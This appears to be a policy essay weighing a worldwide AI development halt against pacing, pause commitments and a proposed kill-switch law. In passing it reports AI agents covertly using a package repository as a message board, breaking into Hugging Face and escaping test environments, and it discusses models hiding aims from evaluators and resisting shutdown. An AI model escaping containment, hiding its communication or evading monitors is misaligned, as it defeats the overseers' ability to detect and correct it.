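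To prevent more dangerous agents, a halt has to cover the later stages of training, which MIRI tries to do with a separate limit of 10²³ operations. Nobody has published good evidence of how much more dangerous a developer could make an existing model within that limit.

### When a country gains by stopping

One company that stops alone achieves little. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* guesses that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10%, and might speed it up if that company's staff and computers went to the industry leader. A law can stop every company in a country, but stopping companies in other countries is harder.

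Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to work out when a country would want to stop out of pure self-interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, two countries compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. To win safely is worth 1. To lose safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so if *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its AI, both countries get −*C*. A country's expected payoff is

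*P* × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *P*) × [*t*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *t*)*C*]

Here *P* is a country's chance of winning, *s* is the chance that its victory would be safe, and *t* is the chance that its rival's would be. A country that pauses and still wins is certain to keep control, while one that races and wins has an 85% chance of doing so, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers.

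Racing also improves a country's chance of winning. If two equally capable countries make the same choice, each wins half the time. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins about 82% of the time when uncertainty about the technology is low. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and the rival pauses, a country does better by pausing too when *C* is at least 1.6. If the rival races, the country still does better by pausing when *C* is at least 8.9.

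When *C* is below 1.6, both countries race, even if they know they would be better off if both paused. When it is above 8.9, both pause, regardless of what each expects the other to do. Between those values, each wants to pause only if the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. A smaller advantage for the winner makes pausing easier. If *W* is 0.7, the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

A gap between the countries makes it harder to persuade the one that is behind to pause. If the leader would win 73% of the time when both make the same choice, it should join a mutual pause once *C* reaches 0.4, but its rival should do so only once *C* reaches 2.8. With a bigger gap, at some values of *C* the leader should pause whatever its rival does, and the rival should race to overtake it.

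Extinction makes *C* very large. A government that thought extinction was just ten times as bad as victory is good would pause whatever an equally matched rival did. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the danger this way, citing opinion polls and the AI safety institutes several countries have set up. Little of this evidence concerns China's leaders.

### The same game with a catastrophe both countries survive

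In the original model, a country that wins and then loses control gets nothing from winning. A recoverable catastrophe does less harm, and the country may still have the best AI in the world after it recovers.

The payoffs are easy to adapt. Let *W* now be the money value of being ahead, *D* the harm that a catastrophe does to each country, and *r* the chance that a winner who raced causes one. If the rival halts, racing raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82% but brings an 82% × *r* chance of catastrophe. So it should halt too if

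0.32 × *W* < 0.82 × *r* × *D*

If the rival races, halting still gives up 32 percentage points of the chance of winning, but it prevents a catastrophe only in the 18% of cases in which the country would win anyway. Halting then pays only if

0.32 × *W* < 0.18 × *r* × *D*

The catastrophe in the earlier example, which kills one person in 80, would kill about 4.3 million people in the United States. At Jones's value of $10 million a life, the harm would be about $43 trillion. The table shows how small the value of being ahead must be for a halt to serve American interests.

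| Chance that a winner who raced causes the catastrophe | Halt pays if the rival halts and being ahead is worth less than | Halt pays even if the rival races and being ahead is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2.2 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| 15% | $16 trillion | $4 trillion |

If the catastrophe were extinction, every amount in the table would be at least 80 times as large, and a mutual halt would be worthwhile for almost any prize, whereas for a recoverable catastrophe it is worthwhile only in some cases. Suppose being ahead in AI raised American output by 1% for ten years, a prize worth about $3 trillion. The United States should then join a mutual halt if the risk is 15% but not if it is 2%. At 15% it would also have a reason to halt alone, but a weak one, because a prize a third larger would outweigh it.

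The prize is smaller in this game too, which helps cooperation, because being ahead with AI short of superintelligence probably does not decide who rules the world. But governments also fear military defeat, and one that thought better AI would win a war might value it at far more than $16 trillion. Cooperation also depends on where the harm falls. A pandemic would reach both countries, but sabotage of power stations might hurt only the country whose AI did it, which would give its rival less reason to care.

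Both versions leave out what people lose by waiting. In the original model, a country that pauses still builds superintelligence, only more safely, so the pause does not delay anyone's medicine. A real halt does delay it, and has to satisfy both the rule in the previous section and the rule in this one. So a recoverable catastrophe can justify cooperation between self-interested rivals, but only if its probability is fairly high or the lead is not worth much.

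### China and the problem of enforcement

The usual objection to an American halt is that China would keep developing AI. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued that a halt by one country alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence and over $53 billion of investment.

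MIRI largely agrees about a halt by one country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt on anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover the whole world.

However, catching up is easier than moving ahead. Chinese laboratories have trained models on the answers of American models, but this method can't take them past the American models. If American development halted, they would have to make the next advances themselves, so their progress might slow once they caught up. A short halt might therefore set the United States back less than the objection suggests, but a long one would still give up the lead.

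A halt meant to prevent recoverable catastrophes also needs less complete enforcement than the one MIRI proposes. MIRI argues that a single superintelligence built anywhere could end humanity. Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has nearly universal membership but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. A halt on weaker AI with a similar record might still be a success, because fewer companies would be running dangerous agents and there would be fewer chances for something to go wrong. Misuse of open-weight models is an exception, since one developer outside the agreement could publish a model that anyone could use.

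Enforcement would also be more limited. A government that believes superintelligence will kill everyone may think it worth risking a war to stop a rival's project. But attacking a nuclear power's data centres to prevent a catastrophe from which humanity could recover would be reckless, because the war could easily be worse. A halt justified only by these lesser risks would therefore have to rely on inspections, export controls and sanctions. The inspections may be weak where they matter most. In MIRI's draft, surprise inspections require the consensus of a council that at first consists only of the United States and China, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. If one did, the other would have to rely on its own spies.

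The two governments' talks in autumn 2026 did not come close to such an agreement. After a summit in September, Axios reported that the United States had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. The American treasury secretary was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks contained that promise.

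None of these points limits what either country may train or lets one inspect the other's chips. But MIRI does not expect countries to start with limits and inspections. Its plan begins with measures that build confidence and make each side's work more visible. A channel for incidents could be one of these measures if both governments use it.

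## Whether measures short of a halt would be enough

A worldwide halt would be hard to agree on and enforce, so it matters whether an easier measure would be enough. The fifth premise is that none would be. That premise is false if better safeguards, slower development or a power to shut models down would remove so much of the danger that what remained would not justify a halt.

### What a halt would have to add

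The benefit of a halt is only the risk it removes beyond what milder measures would remove. In the earlier example, a catastrophe kills 100 million people and a year's delay leads to a million deaths. A halt that halves the risk prevents as many expected deaths as it causes if the risk is 2% a year. If milder measures have already removed half of the risk, the halt can only halve what remains, so the original risk must have been 4%. The table extends this calculation to other cases and assumes that the milder measures cause no harm.

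| Share of the risk that cheaper measures remove | Original yearly risk at which a halt breaks even, if 100 million die | The same, if everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.025% |
| Half | 4% | 0.05% |
| Three quarters | 8% | 0.1% |
| Nine tenths | 20% | 0.25% |

Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, about 1% a year, can therefore favour a halt even if lesser measures would remove 90% of that risk. Justifying a halt by the risk of a recoverable catastrophe alone requires showing either that lesser measures would achieve little or that the risk is far higher than any published evidence suggests.

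Measures short of a halt also work best against dangers that people can describe. The attacks of summer 2026 depended on open networks, impossible tasks and missing filters, all of which testers can fix. DNA screening and user vetting are similarly specific measures against biological weapons. To guard against a superintelligence, people would have to block methods they had never thought of.

But weaker systems can surprise people too, as OpenAI's agents did when they used a software package repository as a message board. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants mandatory audits of AI developers, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

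### Slowing down without stopping

The main alternative to a halt is pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. It became prominent on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signers. The statement had 1,324 signers by 2 August, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

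The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to do not want a pause.

Some signatories do not want progress to be slower than it is now. In thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, one of them, says he has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". He and others expect AI to take over AI research. Progress could then become explosive, and they want to be able to prevent that. This kind of pacing offers little to someone who thinks the very next models will be dangerous.

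Amodei's September essay goes further. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders should confirm that they have. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each leading company gives a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished models.
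2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and researchers would have learned little about alignment from studying them. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

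This is a good reason to prefer pacing to an early halt, since researchers would keep getting new models to study and patients would keep getting the benefits. But on a slower schedule, the company still builds the next model. If safety research has not succeeded by then, pacing has only postponed the danger, unless someone can stop the company from continuing.

Anthropic has committed to the first step, and Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI will admit independent evaluators too. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of the agents' messages in late May, so an evaluator with an employee's access could have learned of the problem more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI's own staff had that access and did not see why the messages mattered. To do more than the staff did, evaluators would have to be better at recognising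 danger or freer to press their concerns.

Evaluators are not entirely free while they depend on a company's invitation, as the drafting compromises in Wijk and colleagues' account of the attack show. Amodei wants governments to require the other leading companies to admit evaluators, which would reduce this problem.

The second step may currently be illegal. Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it might prevent a coordinated pause. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted by thezvi, proposes using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government protect approved agreements between companies from antitrust claims. The companies could then agree on delays between large increases in capability.

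Pachocki supports slowing down without waiting for an agreement. In a post on 6 September, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*, he wrote that he expects and hopes for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". He fears nobody is prepared for the consequences if machine intelligence keeps rising rapidly. If he is right, no laboratory can responsibly keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

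OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. So a company can stop without waiting for its rivals, at least briefly. But OpenAI paused only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and by early September it had given its new model, GPT-6 Astra, a limited release.

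### Promises to stop at a threshold

Under a conditional commitment, a developer continues for now but promises to stop if its models become too dangerous for its safeguards. If the promise is reliable, this is close to an ideal substitute for a halt, because nobody gives up any benefits until the danger arises.

Several companies have promised to pause development under certain conditions. In an August 2026 letter, which thezvi reprints, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted three of these promises and told the companies' leaders to keep them. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta promised to stop development if a model reached a "critical" level of risk that the company could not reduce. That same year, OpenAI promised to halt further development at its own "critical" threshold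 until it had strong safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. The Next Web reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that this decision was one of the complaints of the statement's organisers. Anthropic can still choose to slow down, as it later did with its next flagship model, but outsiders can no longer count on it to stop.

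A company can withdraw a promise of this kind as soon as keeping it would hurt its business. "Pacing the Frontier" acknowledged that no laboratory can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". That pressure is greatest when models are most capable, which is also when a promise to stop is most likely to apply. Anthropic's decision is therefore stronger evidence that any company's voluntary promise guarantees little than that Anthropic cares little about safety.

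Even a company that keeps its promise decides for itself whether the condition has been met. Several outside experts thought the attack on Hugging Face might have crossed OpenAI's critical threshold, but OpenAI had not confirmed this when Nolan wrote in late July. The following month, according to thezvi, OpenAI did invoke the threshold for Astra. It locked the model down and took extra precautions, while Altman made clear that he still meant to release it soon. The commitment may have worked as intended if those precautions were good enough, but OpenAI also judged whether they were.

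Good faith would not help if a company's tests failed to detect the danger, and METR was not confident in Anthropic's.

The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks companies should stop now without waiting for each other. He denies that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. He thinks the danger is already so great that it is rational for a single laboratory to stop, and that this would make it easier for others to follow. thezvi was not ready to agree, but was much less sure than two weeks earlier. Irving's argument depends on the risk being high, as did the game between two countries in the previous section.

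A law could turn a voluntary promise into a duty. The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). That would halt one company's development, on a condition the company could not rewrite. The secretary might still decline to use the power, and thezvi points out that the original bill would also have prevented the states from stepping in. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to require audits of AI that helps build its successors.

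### The AI Kill Switch Act

A power to shut models down would restrict development even less, since work could go on until something went wrong. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year.

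Such a company would have to be able to cut off users, stop the system from running and shut it down altogether. It would have 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a shutdown. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.

An incident can be far smaller than a catastrophe. It counts if a system resists a shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor or obtains its own weights without permission. Unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage also counts. These triggers are sensible for AI short of superintelligence because several of them would occur early in a rogue deployment, while people could still end it.

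However, the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and all the attacks on outsiders that developers and AISI disclosed last summer began in tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which also involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a court might decide that the exclusion ended when the agents got out. But it does not define "other structured testing", which gives a company ample room to argue that the exclusion still applied.

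thezvi supports the bill but sees three more gaps. A new product is not covered at first, because the revenue test looks at the previous year. Open-weight models are exempt. And a company could afford the maximum fine for defying an order, $20 million a day. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) carries a headline that puts OpenAI's revenue at nearly $70 billion a year, or about $190 million a day, so the fine would take little more than a tenth of it. The department could also ask the attorney general to go to court, which might worry a company more.

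On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, after which he would have to introduce it again. It may then have a better chance, since Democrats will control both chambers and he will be one of their leaders in the House. But AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on what a final law should include.

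### Objections from both sides

Critics who want stronger measures object that pacing leaves the companies in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but asks why the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company", because the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web, the signers range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

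These critics have a good example in the agreement that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. But the agreement is voluntary, and NDTV Profit notes that it sets no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other".

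Amodei replies that he wants laws as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he sets out principles for legislation and argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers build AI and how societies govern it, so it is not fixed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for the superintelligence it is racing to build, but concedes that safeguards in practice solve most of the problems with today's systems. This concession counts against the fifth premise for weaker AI, especially because thezvi thinks superintelligence would probably be fatal without much greater effort.

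Opponents of any slowdown suspect the companies of a different motive. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* quotes the editors of National Review, who fear that regulation would "entrench" Anthropic and OpenAI as "virtual utilities" and let China overtake the United States. Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also wrote that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders into "oblivion and bankruptcy", which is hard to reconcile with National Review's fear that regulation would entrench them.

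The fear of entrenchment has some basis, because large companies can pay for auditors more easily than small ones. But a limit on the pace of the most capable models would mainly hold back the companies that build them and give smaller ones time to catch up. The Kill Switch Act exempts companies below its revenue limit altogether. O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. Even if some signers were insincere, that would only be a reason to check their evidence, and much of the evidence about Hugging Face came from investigators outside OpenAI.

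When Trump said "hoax", he was dismissing a takeover that destroys the world. The argument from weaker AI requires only a recoverable catastrophe, so his dismissal doesn't answer it either. By the end of September he supported outside auditors, though he still opposed new government rules. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* describes this support as a change of position.

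Other Republicans said the companies could deal with the problem themselves. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought they could "self-regulate", and Vice President JD Vance told them, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." A company that stopped on its own would leave AI development to its competitors, which is why the companies said they were asking the government to help.

A better objection from supporters of a halt is that these measures will take too long. In December, the group Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze campaign. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. The timing is tight, since Amodei's botnet might be possible as early as March 2027 and the Kill Switch Act allows 90 days just to write the first rules.

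But a law imposing a halt would have to pass the same slow Congress, where the leading proposals are for safety standards, independent evaluations and incident reports. The delay in passing those measures is a reason for a halt only if a halt could come sooner. A president who wanted a short halt might not have to wait for Congress, since the White House shut down two of Anthropic's models quickly in June. Aroneanu's argument would justify a short halt that lasted until the other measures were ready.

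### When a halt would be unnecessary

A measure has to meet certain conditions before it can replace a halt for the dangers it addresses, but it doesn't have to address every danger.

| Measure | A halt is unnecessary if | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against specific dangers | The dangers people know about make up most of the risk, and nobody releases equally dangerous open-weight models | Companies use many safeguards, but open-weight models escape most of them |
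| Pacing | Safety research keeps up with each new model, and someone can refuse the next one if it does not | Anthropic has delayed one training run, but companies share no limit |
| Embedded evaluators | They recognise danger in time, and someone has to act on their warnings | Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit them |
| Promises to stop at a threshold | Outsiders judge the threshold, tests work before the danger arrives, and the company cannot withdraw | Companies judge themselves, and Anthropic has dropped its promise to stop alone |
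| Kill switch | The danger shows itself early, in copies the developer still controls | The bill is in committee |

Every measure after the first depends on somebody noticing the danger in time. If a model could hide its aims from its developer and the evaluators, even during tests, these measures might all fail together. A halt would still prevent more capable versions of such a model, because it does not require anyone to know which models are dangerous. This is the best argument for the fifth premise, and it applies mainly to misalignment. It is weaker for misuse because developers can examine what users ask for, unless the users run the model themselves.

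## Whether the case depends on when superintelligence arrives

The five premises lead to the conclusion that development should halt, regardless of when superintelligence arrives. People can reach that conclusion in three ways, and how long they would halt development depends on which one they take.

The strict version of the case counts only the harm that weaker AI could do by itself, so it has to hold even if superintelligence is impossible. Supporters of the agnostic version think superintelligence may come but take no view on when. They count the same harm, and add that a halt now would leave governments with inspectors, rules and experience in case they later have to stop something worse. In the derivative version, weaker AI is dangerous because it helps companies build superintelligence. Shapira (2026), in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, lists an example,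 a September New York Times article in which Ezra Klein called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors.

The table shows what each version supports, depending on when superintelligence would arrive if nobody stopped.

| Version | In 2028 | In 2045 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | A short halt at most | A halt of up to a few years, if it leads to lasting safeguards | The same, and the delay costs less |
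| Agnostic | A short halt now, which governments can extend | A short halt now, and the means to repeat it | The same halt as the strict version, since the practice turns out to be unnecessary |
| Derivative | A halt of several years, starting now | No halt yet, but one before AI takes over AI research | No halt |

The derivative version of the case is that development of weaker AI should halt because it leads to superintelligence, so this version fails if superintelligence is impossible. If superintelligence is two decades away, today's models probably contribute little to it, and development doesn't need to halt yet.

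The strict version also depends on the date, though less obviously. In the earlier example, the yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people is 0.5%, and a year's delay leads to a million deaths. Suppose a one-year halt gives people time to build safeguards that halve the risk in every later year. If superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2045, the safeguards work for about 19 years and prevent 19 × 0.0025 × 100 million = 4.75 million deaths on average. If superintelligence makes them obsolete after two years, they prevent only 500,000, half the number lost to the delay. The strict version is therefore most convincing to someone who expects superintelligence late or never.

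This works only if people could not build the safeguards without a halt. If they could, but would finish two years later, the halt adds only two years of protection and prevents 500,000 deaths, regardless of when superintelligence arrives.

The benefits that a halt would delay also depend on when superintelligence would arrive. If it would arrive in 2028 and go well, stopping now would delay the medical advances it could bring, and a year's delay might result in tens of millions of deaths. Even someone who ignores the dangers of superintelligence has to consider its possible benefits.

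### Newport's case for intervention

Cal Newport shares the strict version's view of the future. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that making language models larger will not be nearly enough. He regards the idea that models will program their own far better successors as a story futurists have told since the 1960s. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

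He still wants someone to intervene. He argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do, and he blames this belief for the reckless testing behind the attack on Hugging Face. After several Anthropic employees wrote online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people, he decided that the companies would never reform.

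Most of his reasons support safer conduct rather than a halt. He calls the harms entirely avoidable if companies make useful products and follow sensible safety rules. He asks readers not to take his essay as a call to abandon AI research, and points out that systems that drive cars or predict protein shapes have little to do with language models. The harm he expects is also too small to justify a halt, since damage to property and business is a poor reason for one even on the scale of the botnet Amodei fears.

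If these companies are incapable of reform, as Newport thinks, then stopping their work on large language models might be the only way to make them safe. But a company that won't reform by itself may still obey inspectors who can fine it or close its laboratory, and Newport gives no reason to think that inspectors would fail. A reader of his essay also doubted that the beliefs of two companies explain the problem, because models from Meta and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had escaped from their test environments too.

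Another reader thought that even without superintelligence, AI agents could do immense harm by exploiting flaws in banking and communications faster than people can repair them. Someone who agrees with Newport about superintelligence and with this reader about the damage could start to build a strict case for a halt, whereas Newport's own case is for regulation.

### Whether to stop now or later

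Many people who accept that a halt may be necessary would rather wait. They expect better models to help more with safety research, and they think the public will tolerate only a limited halt. They also fear that an unnecessary halt would discredit the idea of halting, and they believe that existing models are not yet dangerous.

The researcher Katja Grace, who wants to stop as soon as possible, replies that some models already seem somewhat dangerous, that nobody can tell how dangerous the new ones are, and that they are improving very fast. She argues that by the time everyone is confident of the danger, it will be late to begin a process that takes a long time. Critics question whether it would take a long time. In June the White House quickly shut down two of Anthropic's models, and they think the White House could stop development at the main American companies almost as fast and work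 out the details afterwards. An agreement with China would take much longer, because each country would need a way to check on the other. Grace's argument therefore applies more to a worldwide halt than to an American one.

Grace also argues that stopping once would make it easier to stop again, since nobody should want to try it for the first time when everything depends on it. Her critics mention the Covid-19 lockdowns, from which governments learned a lot but which also left organised opposition to anything similar. A halt on AI development would disrupt daily life far less than a lockdown, because people could keep using existing models. But if nothing bad happened, many would conclude it was a false alarm. Whether an early halt helps or hinders a later one probably depends on whether it achieves something visible.

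Grace's case includes little about how hard it would be to stop later. Dickens (2026) addresses this in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, where AI counts as human-level if it can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Such AI would be extremely profitable, so companies would lobby harder against stopping. A leading company that had planned to use its lead for safety work would be under great pressure to convince itself that it could safely continue. Society might also have changed so much by then that today's plans would no longer work.

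His remaining argument, about enforcement, is the most persuasive. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up the development of more capable AI, and will probably be better at that because progress in capabilities is easier to measure than progress in safety. If one person in a garage with the latest model can do research that once took a team of PhDs, inspectors will find that research much harder to detect.

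Dickens himself gives the best argument against his view. He says the public already dislikes AI and, if it starts to take people's jobs, may demand a halt strongly enough to overcome the companies' resistance. He hopes this is true but does not think it is a reason to wait. He also admits that building political support takes so long that a halt "as soon as possible" might not come until AI reaches human level anyway.

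Amodei is the best-known person to argue that it was right to wait. He writes that studying alignment in the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Amodei is probably right that alignment researchers have learned more from later models, but other work did not need to wait for them. Governments could have used a pause in 2023 to make DNA screening compulsory or to learn how to inspect data centres. For the strict version, which is largely about misuse, this work matters at least as much as alignment. His premise also gives us no way to decide when to stop, because next year's models will always be more instructive than this year's. He gives two other reasons for slowing down now, the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building new AI.

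Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, treats restraint as a way to buy time for safety work, so its value depends on how fast that work lowers the risk. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. Even assuming a safe superintelligence would end both these deaths and these other risks, another year's delay is worthwhile to someone who cares mainly about humanity's long future if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by about 0.1 percentage point. For someone who cares mainly about people now alive, it must lower the risk by about 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

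For people now alive, his threshold is far higher than the 0.0125 percentage points in the earlier example of extinction, because he supposes that superintelligence would save nearly everyone who now dies in a year, while that example assumes that better AI would save a million. The obvious weakness of his argument is that nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the risk. Carlsmith himself criticises supporters of a halt who ignore this rate and talk as if a risk of 1% or less were enough to justify one.

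Like Bostrom, Carlsmith notes that waiting is more harmful if AI has already made biological attacks easier. He mentions this as a reason to stop earlier, if anyone stops at all, and here his argument comes closest to the strict version.

He does not think a halt could last for decades. He cites nearly the same rate of improvement in training methods as Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a leader that had stopped in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress might slow during a halt, because fewer people would be working on it and they would have less computing power for experiments. But unless governments can police both research and chips, all three versions can justify only as much time as a halt would last.

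### Why short timelines blur the distinction

These disputes assume there will be a period when weaker AI is the main danger. That period could be very short, judging by METR's finding that progress at Anthropic is now about twice as fast as before.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that AI progress could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in computing did not cause the speed-up. It attributes around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considers this very weak evidence.

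People are still in charge of the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw some signs that AI will soon contribute more by itself. METR found no significant bottleneck to progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding because it changed its mind several times during the investigation.

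The result surprised specialists. Zvi notes in the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days. In August its most bullish member had put the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 at 50%. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all think such AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65% (quoted by Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*).

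If they are right, a model well short of superintelligence in the spring might help build a superintelligent one by the autumn. Governments would have to halt the same work in the same data centres whether they wanted to stop that model from escaping or from building a successor. The strict version would also lose the years in which lasting safeguards could make up for what a halt would sacrifice.

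Paul Christiano mostly makes the derivative argument, with a very early date for superintelligence, though his warning could easily be read as one about weaker AI. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, sees a risk that a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, and might succeed. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports that he gives a one-in-three chance that within a year, if nobody slows down, there could be *superintelligence* powerful enough to do it.

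His reason for slowing down now also supports the agnostic version. He says AI companies' security is too weak to protect a very powerful model while they hold it back for safety reasons, so there is a good chance that the model or the methods behind it would leak or be stolen. Stopping later will therefore do little good unless companies improve their security first. They could do some of this without a halt, but they would have less time.

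The forecasts have shifted, which is a reason not to rely on any one date. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that at the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its prediction for superintelligence later, to 2034. By April 2026 its leader had moved his date for AI that replaces software engineers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These are different milestones, but the revisions changed direction within four months.

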